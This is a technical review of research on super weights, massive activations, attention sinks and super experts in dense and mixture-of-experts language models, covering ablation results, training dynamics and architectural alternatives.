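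The jump between 70% and 100% is more informative. Masking the 70% of channels with the largest scales did no harm, so the channels the model needs are probably among the remaining 30%. Two comparisons by Shi and colleagues support this. Accuracy fell substantially when they masked the channels with the largest activations, and also when they masked random channels, which would sometimes include the spike. Their method may work because it leaves the spike in place.

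Full masking also helps explain the collapse after zeroing. It sets the first token's entire vector to zero at the input to attention, so the heads have no magnified leftover values to use. Accuracy still fell to about the level of guessing on four of the five tests, so losing the sink seems to be enough to cause severe damage, even without unfamiliar values in its place.

Fine-tuning the model with the first token fully masked removed most of this damage. The fine-tuned model reached 62.24%, about two points below normal. The collapse therefore reflects how the trained layers depend on one another, and later layers can largely learn to work without this input.

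Some of the results for full masking don't fit the claim that removing the sink consistently harms a model. In the version fine-tuned on mathematics, full masking changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 20.3% to 20.9%. Accuracy on harder problems fell only from 43.0% to 38.3%. It isn't clear why masking severely damaged the instruction-following version but not this one. GSM8K answers were limited to 128 tokens, which may have kept all scores low and hidden some of the damage.

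### Protection against small disturbances

A different proposal is that massive activations make a network more robust. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to alter the output. For language models, they changed the token vectors slightly and checked whether the predicted next token stayed the same.

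Their explanation starts from a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Each unit has a boundary where its input w · x + b is zero. As long as a small change to x crosses no boundary, the network responds to it in a simple, linear way. The distance from x to a unit's boundary is

`|w · x + b| / ‖w‖`

If one entry of x is enormous and the unit gives it enough weight, this distance is large, so a small disturbance can't move x to the boundary.

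To test the idea, they zeroed the largest activations in several networks and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen activations. They also counted the boundaries crossing a small neighbourhood of each input.

| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy, % | Predictions unchanged by the attack, % | Nearby boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.5 | 59.4 | 12 |
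| | 4 largest | 26.0 | 2.0 | 43 |
| | 4 random | 63.7 | 57.3 | 12 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2 | 6.6 | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1 | 1.0 | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6 | 6.1 | 2,518 |

The large activations clearly matter to both models, and the number of nearby boundaries rises as predicted, but it is harder to say whether the activations exist to provide robustness. A damaged model often gives its top token only a small lead over the next one, so a slight disturbance can change the prediction more easily. The damage alone could explain the attack results. Pythia 160M also had little robustness to lose, since the attack changed more than 93% of its predictions even when the model was intact.

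Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves out attention and normalisation. Omitting normalisation is serious because the guarantee requires a spike large enough to keep every boundary at a chosen distance, but RMSNorm limits any entry to 64 in a model with 4,096 channels, however large the spike was. RMSNorm could still provide some protection on a spiking token, because it shrinks the other channels, including any small disturbance in them.

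In the Pythia models, every token has large activations, so this protection could apply wherever the model makes a prediction. In Llama-2-7B, at most two tokens have them. The other tokens have no spike of their own to keep them away from the boundaries, so the robustness explanation doesn't directly apply to the Llama models in which a single weight is critical.

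## Do mixture-of-experts models depend on a few experts in the same way?

Nearly all the models examined so far are dense, meaning they use every parameter to process every token. Many other recent models, including DeepSeek-R1 and some versions of Qwen3, are mixtures of experts. In most or all of their layers, many smaller MLP blocks, called experts, replace the single MLP block, and only a few of them run on each token. Because the work is spread over hundreds or thousands of experts, one might expect such a model to depend less on any one of them.

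### Experts and the router

Each expert has its own W_gate, W_up and W_down, like the MLP block of a dense model. A small matrix called the router scores every expert for the current token, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

`G = softmax(W_router h)`

The layer runs only the k experts with the largest shares (top-k selection) and adds up their outputs, weighted by those shares:

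`MoE(h) = Σ G_i · MLP_i(h)`, summed over the k selected experts

Suppose four experts get shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. The layer runs the first two and multiplies their outputs by 0.5 and 0.3. Some models, including Qwen3, first rescale the selected shares to add up to 1, which here gives 0.625 and 0.375.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, or 6,144 in total, and runs eight per layer for each token. DeepSeek's models also have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores.

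Experts take up most of a mixture-of-experts model's memory. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) report in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that experts contain 116 of the 122 billion parameters in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Engineers would therefore like to delete the experts that matter least, and many seem expendable. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) disabled the 3,072 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B with the lowest activation scores, half of the total. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only from 8.01 to 10.90.

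Models also don't always depend on a particular expert. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports that removing one expert that the router normally selects for a concept, such as religion or clock times, didn't reliably hurt predictions about that concept more than removing a comparable expert did.

### Three conditions for a super expert

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, looked for the source of massive activations in mixture models. They ran each model on web text and recorded the largest value that each expert's down-projection produced. They call an expert a super expert if it meets three conditions:

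- Its largest value is above the 99.5th percentile of all experts' largest values.
- Its largest value is more than a tenth of the largest value from any expert.
- It is in a layer where massive activations form.

| Model | Experts | Super experts | Largest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3 | 744, 540, 430, then 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | 616, 536, 171, falling to 67 for the tenth |
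| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | 1,782 | 2 | 1,424, 462, then 112.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 256 | 1 | 5,600, then 302 |

The counts for Qwen3, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral stayed the same when Su and colleagues lowered the second threshold from 10% to 7% of the maximum and moved the percentile between 95 and 99.9. This check did not include DeepSeek-R1, whose count is less clear-cut because its tenth-largest value is only just above the cutoff of 61.6.

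The third condition excludes experts in the final layers, some of which also produce very large values. Removing three such experts from Qwen3's last layer raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

The same super experts appeared whether the text was English, Chinese, mathematics, code, law or medicine. Further training didn't change which experts these were. Su and colleagues found the same three in four versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the base model to the later instruction-following and reasoning versions. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports the same three for two of these versions.

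### Removing them

Su and colleagues skipped the super experts whenever the router selected them. As controls, they skipped an equal number of randomly chosen experts, either anywhere in the model or only in the same layers. The table shows the same-layer control.

| Model and test | Intact | Without super experts | Without random experts from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, WikiText-2 perplexity | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.70 |
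| Average of nine tests, % | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2024, % | 80.0 | 0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, perplexity | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.36 |
| MATH-500, % | 97.6 | 4.0 | 98.0 |
| AIME 2024, % | 79.3 | 0 | 78.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, perplexity | 3.84 | 6.23 | 3.85 |
| Average of nine tests, % | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, perplexity | 6.31 | 10.75 | 6.32 |
| Average of nine tests, % | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.2 |

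AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems. Eight of the nine tests in the averages are multiple-choice.

In Qwen3, as in Llama-7B, removing a small, critical part of the model does far more damage than ordinary pruning. When Cheng and colleagues disabled 3,072 experts, perplexity rose by about a third, but disabling three super experts raised it almost sevenfold.

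The control is weaker for DeepSeek-R1. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which run on every token, while nearly all randomly chosen experts run on only a small fraction of tokens. Skipping a shared expert therefore changes the model much more. Su and colleagues also removed ten experts with large outputs from R1's last layer, one of them shared, and the model didn't fall into repetition. This partly addresses the problem, but removing five other shared experts from the middle layers would be a fairer comparison.

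R1 also differs in that its super experts are spread between layers 8 and 35, much deeper than the first few layers, where most known super weights lie.

### Why long answers fail when perplexity barely moves

Removing R1's super experts increased its loss on WikiText-2 by about 0.44 per token, compared with an increase of 5.4 from removing Llama-7B's super weight. The typical probability R1 gives the correct next token fell only from 30% to 19%, but the damaged model solves no AIME problems.

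Part of the reason is that perplexity is measured by giving the model the correct text before each prediction, so a bad prediction at one token has no effect on the next. When a model writes an answer, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. If each token carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of an error from which the model couldn't recover, a 100-token answer would avoid such an error about 90% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would avoid one only about once in 22,000 attempts.

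Qwen3's results roughly follow this pattern. Removing its super experts lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 76.1% on ARC-Easy, where it only ranks given answers. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 42.4% on GSM8K, which needs a few lines of working, and to zero on AIME.

The damaged models often failed to reach an answer. On nearly every MATH-500 problem, they repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. R1 scored 5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer.

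But rare errors that build up over time can't explain everything. In one published example, R1's answer broke down after a sentence or two and ended in a string of "the". A model with a perplexity of 5.18 should do better than that if its perplexity is as low on the text it is writing. The damage may be worse on mathematical problems than on Wikipedia articles. Measuring the damaged model's perplexity on solutions written by the intact model would test this.

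The failure therefore looks different from the collapse of a dense model. Llama-7B without its super weight could hardly predict the next word of ordinary text. The damaged mixture models can still do this, with perplexities only 1.6 to 7 times as high as before, but they can't produce a coherent long answer. Qwen3, the closest to the dense case, still wrote fluent sentences about a polynomial problem but kept restating the task.

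Su and colleagues suggest that the repetition occurs because the model can no longer recognise where text should end. Their evidence comes from a dense model, Llama-3.2-1B, where they trained a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into simpler features, on the output of the layer 1 MLP. The features most closely linked to the model's super weights responded strongly to the end-of-text token.

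However, Wesel saw the opposite effect in Qwen3. Zeroing one weight in each super expert made the token that ends a message 16% more likely, and the model often stopped immediately. The link to the end-of-text token might instead arise because that token separates documents, and separators such as full stops and line breaks can carry massive activations.

### How the experts build the spike

In Qwen3, the router gives the super experts far larger shares on the first token than on other tokens, where it spreads the shares fairly evenly across all experts. The massive activation then builds up in three steps, as one super expert in each of layers 1 to 3 (numbers 68, 92 and 82, in that order) adds an extreme value to the first token.

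The router thus adds one more selection step to the mechanism in dense models. In a dense MLP block, a token gets a spike if it lines up with the right rows of W_gate and W_up. Here the router must also send the token to the right expert, whose contribution is roughly

`G_i × W_down[j,k] × a_k`

where j is the residual channel that receives the spike and a_k is the value in the expert's intermediate channel k.

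Su and colleagues tested the stages by removing the experts and measuring the massive activations on 100 web texts. Removing the super expert in one layer eliminated that layer's contribution, and removing all three eliminated the massive activations.

They present this gradual build-up as a difference from dense models, where the spike usually appears in a single layer, but there are exceptions on both sides. Mixtral has only one super expert, so its spike comes from one layer, while the dense Qwen2.5-7B builds its spike in two step-up blocks.

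The massive activation turns the first token into an attention sink, as it does in dense models. To measure the loss of the sink, Su and colleagues compared the attention to the first token before and after removal:

`decay = 1 − average over heads of (attention after / attention before)`

If a head's attention to the first token drops from 60% to 6%, its decay is 90%. Averaged over heads, the decay was around 90% or more throughout Qwen3's layers. Attention heads use the first token as a sink when they have nothing useful to add, so losing the sink disrupts what they contribute to every later token.

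Models may differ in how much they depend on the attention sink. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models*, left every expert in place but stopped tokens in the answer and at the end of the prompt from attending to the first token. On 200 questions, this raised the loss on the model's original answer by 40.6 in Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 1.07 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Hiding a random token instead had almost no effect on either model.

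This could explain why removing super experts raised Qwen3's perplexity almost sevenfold but DeepSeek-V2-Lite's by only 70%. Both models have experts that create massive activations, but Qwen3's later layers seem to rely much more on the resulting attention sink. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only two models.

### Is one weight in each expert enough?

Qwen3's three super experts contain about 14 million parameters, or 0.05% of the model. In September 2025, Wesel tested whether removing a single weight from each would be enough to destroy the model's performance. The company Ceramic AI published the results in a blog post, which was not peer reviewed.

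Wesel adapted Yu and colleagues' activation search to examine each expert separately, and ran it on Qwen3 and three other mixture-of-experts models, including Moonlight. The search found candidate super weights in all four models, but only Qwen3 stopped producing coherent text when they were set to zero. Qwen3's three critical weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified.

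Several details limit what the post can show:

- Wesel measured accuracy on ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 570 out of about 15,000. A score from so few questions has a margin of error of about four points, so the test could detect a collapse but might miss milder damage in the other three models.
- The spikes that appeared only with the demonstration prompt, mentioned earlier, vanished when Wesel averaged over 100 varied prompts. The MMLU test still used candidates from a single prompt, deliberately, to show that such candidates can be false.
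- Wesel generated the sample text at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens much more common, because the damaged Qwen3 often stopped at once under normal settings. This probably made its text look stranger, although the examples from the intact model read normally.

Su and colleagues provide a second test. An appendix to their paper lists one super weight in each of Qwen3's super experts:

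| Layer and expert | Position in the down-projection [row, column] |
|---|---|
| Layer 1, expert 68 | [940, 711] |
| Layer 2, expert 92 | [940, 59] |
| Layer 3, expert 82 | [940, 423] |

All three weights are in row 940, so they write to the same residual channel. Most dense models in Yu and colleagues' directory show the same pattern. After zeroing the three weights, Su and colleagues asked Qwen3 to solve 3x + 7 = 25. It began sensibly but then kept repeating "Wait, no, that's not". Random pruning left its answer intact.

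In both tests, removing three weights was enough to ruin Qwen3's free text, but Su and colleagues show only one example. Neither set of results includes perplexity with just these weights removed, so it isn't clear whether losing them accounts for all the damage from removing the experts. The results also don't show what happens when only one of the three is removed.

Su and colleagues' appendix also covers a dense model, LLaVA-1.5, whose language model derives from Llama-2-7B. It lists super weights at [1415, 7890] and [2533, 7890]. The shared index, 7890, supports the idea that one intermediate spike feeds both of Llama-2-7B's massive activations.

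They list four weights in column 1417 of layer 1's down-projection in Llama-3.2-1B, and zeroing these weights turned the model's answer into nonsense. Qin and colleagues had to mask four critical neurons to break the instruction-tuned version, and those neurons are quite possibly the channels that the four weights feed. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two large weights in a Llama-3.2-1B model with no effect, but their experiment either missed the four weights or removed too few of them.

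### Why might Qwen3 be different?

Wesel attributes Qwen3's fragility to the way it balances load across experts. Most mixture models are trained with an extra loss term that penalises the router for using some experts much more than others. Many models calculate this penalty on each micro-batch, a small portion of the text in one training step. Qwen3 calculates it on the whole batch, so usage can be uneven within a micro-batch as long as it evens out overall. This lets experts specialise more, and Wesel suggests that greater specialisation made single weights indispensable.

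The post reports no experiment on this, because training models both ways would have been too expensive. Whole-batch balancing is probably not necessary for super experts to form, since Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite both have them and both came out before the 2025 paper that Wesel cites for this kind of balancing. It could still affect whether one weight dominates within a super expert.

A simpler possibility is that the spikes in the other three models come from many moderate weights, which the activation search would miss. After Wesel removed the first candidates, some down-projections still had large values at the input or the output, but none had them at both.

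### Do all mixture models have super experts?

Su and colleagues report finding super experts in every mixture-of-experts model they investigated. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) applied the same search to three models in *What We Keep of What We Forget* and found super experts in only one.

That model was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the search found the same two experts as before. Ali and colleagues removed them, sending their tokens to the next-best experts, and compared this with removing two other experts from the same layers.

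| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Average of nine tests, control → super experts removed | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Both super experts | 66.8% → 58.0% | 9.45 → 11.36 |
| Only expert 54 in layer 3 | 67.2% → 62.1% | 9.45 → 9.76 |

Removing both experts lowered performance by 8.9 points. When Ali and colleagues used a good method to choose half of the model's experts for removal, and kept these two, performance fell by about 6 points. Removing expert 54 alone lowered performance by 5 points but raised perplexity by only 3%, so perplexity barely reflected the damage here.

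Perplexity rose less than it did in Su and colleagues' test, where it went from 6.31 to 10.75. This may be partly because the two groups removed the experts in different ways. Su and colleagues left the skipped expert's place empty.

A collapse after removing experts can come from the method of removal rather than from the loss of the experts. Cheng and colleagues disabled the same half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts in several ways. When they left the empty places unfilled and kept the remaining shares as they were, perplexity was 17.21. When they rescaled the remaining shares to add up to 1, which this model doesn't do in training, perplexity was 258,622. Su and colleagues guarded against this problem by using the same removal method in their random controls.

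Ali and colleagues found no super experts in OLMoE or Moonlight. In Moonlight, activations grew smoothly from layer to layer, which is consistent with Wesel finding no critical weight there. OLMoE's residual stream has values about 100 times smaller than DeepSeek-V2-Lite's, so Ali and colleagues also tried a version of the search that ignores absolute size. It identified one expert, but removing it changed average accuracy by only 0.2 points, within the margin of error.

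### What this means for deleting experts

The simplest way to choose which experts to delete is to count how many tokens each one processes and remove the least used. This can be a serious mistake if a model has super experts, because a super expert may matter mainly for one token in each text, so its overall usage can be ordinary or even low.

*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* reports that the three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B ranked in the middle or lower part of their layers by usage, and that deleting the least-used half of the experts removed the one in layer 1.

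Ali and colleagues deleted half the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, choosing them by how often they were used. The model's average accuracy was then about 55%, compared with 61% for a method that also considers how much an expert's output varies. Selecting by usage was the only method they tried on this model that deleted expert 54 in layer 3. Keeping that expert raised accuracy by more than 5 points, which closed 91% of the gap between the two methods on one sample of calibration text and 83% on another.

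So a compression method can avoid most of this damage by checking for super experts first, or by taking into account the size or variation of each expert's output. The second approach will tend to keep super experts automatically, because their outputs are so large.

Running fewer experts per token is less risky than deleting experts permanently. Wang and colleagues halved the number of experts for every token in the prompt, keeping those with the largest shares. The first token's share of attention changed by 1.5% or less in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, because its super experts are usually among those kept. Answers got worse, but restoring the super experts wherever they had been dropped undid at most 8% of the increase in loss.

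Researchers still mostly don't know whether larger and newer models have super experts. Su and colleagues tested super experts in models as large as DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. When Tseng and colleagues pruned Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air, deleting experts by usage gave the worst result of five methods in 43 of 54 comparisons. Losing super experts could have caused these poor results, but usage is a crude measure and could fail for other reasons. Restoring any deleted super experts, as Ali and colleagues did in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, would show how much of the damage came from losing them.

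## How do super weights arise in training, and can a model do without them?

A model has no super weights before training, because its weights start as small random numbers and none stands out. To learn when outliers appear, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each model in its Pythia family, from step 0 to step 143,000. A step is one update of the weights, and each Pythia model processes about 2 million tokens of text per step.

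### An outlier by step 5,000

*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) tracks the weights of Pythia-70m during training. At step 1, the largest weights were about as large as the rest of the distribution would predict. By step 5,000, one weight had grown to about 1.0, nearly ten times the 99th percentile. It was 1.2 at the last step, so most of its growth happened in the first 3.5% of training.

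Ding calls this outlier a super weight, but identified it from the sizes of weights alone, without running the model. This can't show whether removing the weight would harm the model, and nobody seems to have published a test of that. Size alone is weak evidence that removal would do harm, as Subramanian and colleagues found when they chose weights to remove by size.

Ding's figures for OLMo-7B also suggest that most outliers of this kind are not super weights. In at least half of its 32 layers, the largest weight is about 28 times the layer's 99th percentile or more. Yu and colleagues list super weights in only four layers, so at least 12 others have outliers this large but no known super weight.

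One could find when a super weight arises in training by running the activation search on a fully trained Pythia model, then zeroing that weight in each earlier checkpoint.

There is even less evidence on when super experts form. Su and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but all four are finished releases rather than checkpoints from pretraining. The base version already has all three super experts, so they must have formed at some point during pretraining.

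### The growth curve of massive activations

The evidence is better for the massive activations that super weights create. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) ran ten texts through checkpoints of nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each layer, they divided the largest activation by the median.

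No model had massive activations at step 0. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 in the largest. The smallest model therefore never met the usual definition of massive activations, which requires a ratio of about 1,000.

In the first few layers and the last one or two, the ratio rose quickly, peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then fell. In the middle layers it was still rising slowly when training ended. One formula fits both patterns:

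`ratio(t) = A · e^(−bx) · log(x) + K`, where `x = ct + d`

Here t is the training step, and A, b, c, d and K are fitted separately for each layer. The logarithm makes the curve rise ever more slowly, and the exponential eventually pulls it back down towards K. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak where

`b · x · log(x) = 1`

The peak is at x ≈ 5.7 if b is 0.1 and at x ≈ 29.5 if b is 0.01. If b is small enough, the peak comes after the end of training, which gives the pattern of the middle layers.

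The formula explains an average of 98.4% of the variation in the ratio across 188 layers. But it has five adjustable parameters, so it can fit many smooth rises and falls, and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues leave open why the ratio should have this form.

They also tried to predict the five parameters from a model's architecture, such as its depth, width and number of attention heads. The best predictor explained 85% of the variation in K but only about 6% of the variation in c, which strongly affects when the peak occurs. Even the figure for K may be too high, because the data points are layers from the same nine models, so the test layers probably came from models also used to fit the predictor. The abstract's claim that one can predict massive activations before training begins is therefore weakly supported for other model families.

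### Chance selects the channels

The ratio of the largest activation to the median can rise even when the largest activation is shrinking. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes a layer where this happened after the largest activation had peaked, because the median shrank faster. The researchers therefore measured the activations themselves, both in Pythia and in small models they trained from scratch. Their main model has 51 million parameters and was trained on about 2 billion tokens over 40,000 steps.

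Changing the random seed, which determines the random choices in a training run, changed which channels became massive. The largest was channel 207 in one run of the small model and channel 263 in another. Three training runs of Pythia-410m had none of their top three channels in common.

The architecture treats all channels alike before training, so renumbering them would change nothing. The position of a super weight, such as row 2533 in Llama-2-7B, is therefore probably an accident of one training run. Training settles the position early. In Pythia-410m, the three channels that ended up largest were already ahead of the others by about step 4,000.

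The activation then became more concentrated, with the top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length rising from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training.

At step 16,000, Pythia-410m did not depend on any one of these three channels. Zeroing one of them throughout the model lowered average attention to the first token by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points, but zeroing all three lowered it by 8 points, about three times the sum of the separate effects. The critical neurons of two Llama-3.2 models compensate for each other in a similar way.

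However, this test came before most of the concentration and measured attention instead of perplexity. It also removed everything that thousands of weights write to a channel. Repeating it on the final checkpoint would show whether the model becomes more fragile as the activation concentrates.

### How a large weight survives weight decay

Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that updates each weight w as follows:

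`w ← w − η (g + λw)`

Here η is the learning rate and g is the rescaled gradient. The term λw is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. The small model's settings were a peak η of 0.0006 and a λ of 0.1. At that peak rate, a weight with no gradient would lose 0.006% of its value per step, or about 45% over 10,000 steps.

AdamW's rescaling step helps explain why weight decay doesn't prevent super weights, even though it pulls hardest on the largest weights. The step divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so a tiny gradient that always points the same way moves a weight as far as a large one does. If the rescaled gradient g stayed at −1, the weight w would grow until λw equalled 1, so it would reach 10 when the decay coefficient λ is 0.1. Real gradients are less consistent, so growth stops much earlier.

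McClendon and colleagues measured this balance in Pythia-410m, where λ is 0.01. Before rescaling, the gradients on the weights that feed the large channels were about 100 times too weak to offset the decay. After rescaling, they were strong enough, while the gradients for randomly chosen channels stayed near zero. The measurements don't explain which large channels last, because channels that later collapsed had similar values to those that survived.

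The rescaling may also explain why the outliers sit in single channels instead of spreading over many. AdamW rescales each weight separately, so the result depends on the choice of coordinates. McClendon and colleagues cite a test of this idea by Park and colleagues, who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using an optimizer meant to avoid favouring particular coordinates. The model did not develop the usual outliers.

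### What weight decay controls

To test the effect of weight decay directly, McClendon and colleagues continued training their small model from a point near the activation's peak for 8,000 steps, once with weight decay and once without. Both runs used the same data in the same order. The median activation at the sink token kept rising without weight decay. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined as usual.

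This shows that weight decay reverses the growth of the typical activation. The evidence that it also shrinks the massive activation is weaker, because at a constant learning rate that activation levelled off but did not shrink.

They also repeated the continuation with four values of λ, from 0.05 to 0.4. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and lower. The peak's size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling λ roughly halved it.

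They explain this with a balance between growth and decay. Suppose the gradient's push weakens in proportion to 1/m as the activation's size m grows. Then, up to a constant factor,

`rate of growth of m = c/m − λm`

Growth stops when the two terms are equal, at m = √(c/λ). McClendon and colleagues chose the 1/m term to match the four runs, so the model's agreement with them doesn't confirm it on its own. But the equation also implies that early growth follows the square root of time, and the weights feeding the channel did grow that way.

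The equation can't explain the later decline, because its solution levels off and never falls. During the decline at normal weight decay, the combined size of the weights feeding the channel rose from 10.8 to 11.5. The activation shrank because the amount these weights produced per unit of size fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues could not establish why this amount fell.

Sun and colleagues report a similar result at a much larger scale in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In their Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, removing weight decay increased the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and slightly worsened perplexity, from 10.1 to 10.4. So weight decay limits the spike's size but doesn't prevent it.

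### Does training protect the spike itself?

In another experiment, McClendon and colleagues zeroed all the weights feeding the small model's largest channel and resumed training. The channel's activation began to recover within 200 to 300 steps. When they instead doubled the weights during the phase of decline, training pulled the activation back down. A random channel responded less, which suggested that training regulates massive activations in particular.

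But the random channel was also much smaller. For a fairer comparison, they scaled up the 16 largest channels together until the token's vector was as long as it had been after they doubled the largest channel alone. Training removed 71% of the excess length when it was spread over 16 channels and 73% when it came from one. Training seems to respond to the total length of the vector, whichever channels supply it.

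A theory by Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), which McClendon and colleagues build on, offers a reason why that length matters. Many later tokens attend to the sink token, so gradients from all of them accumulate there during training. RMSNorm divides a vector by its typical size, and the gradient flowing back through it shrinks by the same factor:

`gradient before RMSNorm ≤ constant · gradient after RMSNorm / typical size`

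The two spikes in Llama-2-7B give the first token a typical size (root mean square) of about 46. If an ordinary token has a size of 0.2, the spikes reduce this limit on the gradient about 230-fold. A massive activation may therefore protect the sink token from disruptive updates. Chen and colleagues tested this by weakening the gradients that reach the sink through attention's value vectors. The massive activations shrank, but the attention sinks remained.

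McClendon and colleagues checked the formula by removing the large channels one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the vector's typical size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as the theory predicts. Removing the largest channel changed the typical size by only about 5%.

That last figure limits what the small model can show about super weights. Its largest channel is one of many of similar size, whereas in Llama-2-7B two channels account for nearly all of the first token's length. McClendon and colleagues acknowledge that their controls may not carry over to models with such isolated spikes.

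### Training models without spikes or sinks

If massive activations arise because they are useful, a different architecture might provide the same benefit in another way. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing one part of their 7-billion-parameter model at a time and training each version from scratch. They counted an attention head as having a sink if it gave one early position more than 30% of its attention on average.

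| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| RMSNorm after each block as well as before it | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| RMSNorm after each block, and before it only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
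| Attention gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One attention gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Head width of 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The changes to normalisation shrink the activation spike but don't remove the attention sinks. An RMSNorm after each block limits how much the block can add to any channel. With 4,096 channels, the limit is 64 unless the learned scale raises it, so no single block can easily add a value in the thousands.

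DynamicTanh instead applies an S-shaped function to each channel separately, so one extreme value no longer shrinks all the others. A spike then has little benefit, but the first token still becomes an attention sink through another mechanism.

The attention gates reduce both spikes and sinks. Sun and colleagues adapted them from Qiu and colleagues (2025), who had reported the same effect. A gate multiplies the attention output by a number computed from the current token's vector, so it can reduce a head's output directly, without a sink. Models with fixed gates, which can't respond to the text, kept their sinks.

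Narrowing the heads also removes most sinks but makes predictions clearly worse. Narrow heads have fewer dimensions for separating the sink's key from the keys of other tokens, and less capacity for everything else. When Sun and colleagues kept total capacity constant by using 512 heads of width 8, perplexity was 10.7 and 11.0% of heads had a sink.

The model in the last row of the table has a huge spike but few sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts. However, they measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, and this model was never trained to predict tokens that early in a text, so its low sink figure may not describe how it behaves on long texts.

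Sun and colleagues conclude that one can suppress spikes or sinks separately without making the model worse. The perplexities support this for the extra RMSNorm, DynamicTanh and the gates for each channel or head. Perplexity differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could be due to chance, since each result seems to come from a single training run.

It is less clear that the spikes are gone. Only one model in the table has a largest activation below 100, the minimum in the usual definition of a massive activation. The other models may or may not have massive activations, depending on their median activations.

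### Similar designs in other models

Sun, Chen and colleagues added explicit learned biases to attention in their 2024 study of massive activations. These biases supply the constant that massive activations otherwise provide. McClendon and colleagues report that massive activations did not form in models trained this way.

The learned extra score in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models can't supply such a constant, which may be why they still develop massive activations.

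Normalising queries and keys in an otherwise standard model is evidently not enough to prevent massive activations. Qwen3-8B normalises its queries and keys, as Ding notes, and it also has massive activations. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the spike nearly disappeared when query and key normalisation replaced the usual RMSNorm before each block and the model had another RMSNorm after the block.

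### Dependence after training

The removal experiments are strong evidence that some trained models, with up to 30 billion parameters, depend on their super weights. But the experiments don't show that a model needs a super weight to learn to predict text well. Its later layers may have adapted to a spike that happened to form early in training.

There is less evidence that an equally good model can be trained without a super weight. Sun and colleagues greatly reduced massive activations in 7-billion-parameter models without raising perplexity, but they did not zero single weights in any of them. A model without a spike can't have a super weight of the usual kind, but it could still depend on some other weight. In models where a spike of 186 or 520 remains, a single weight might still produce it.

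The models also had little training. Sun and colleagues describe a budget of 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion. Llama-3-8B saw more than 15 trillion. If the lower figure is right, training stopped at about the point where the outlier had appeared in Pythia-70m, and long before activations had finished concentrating in Pythia-410m. A difference in quality could also emerge later in training, or in long answers, whose quality perplexity measures poorly.

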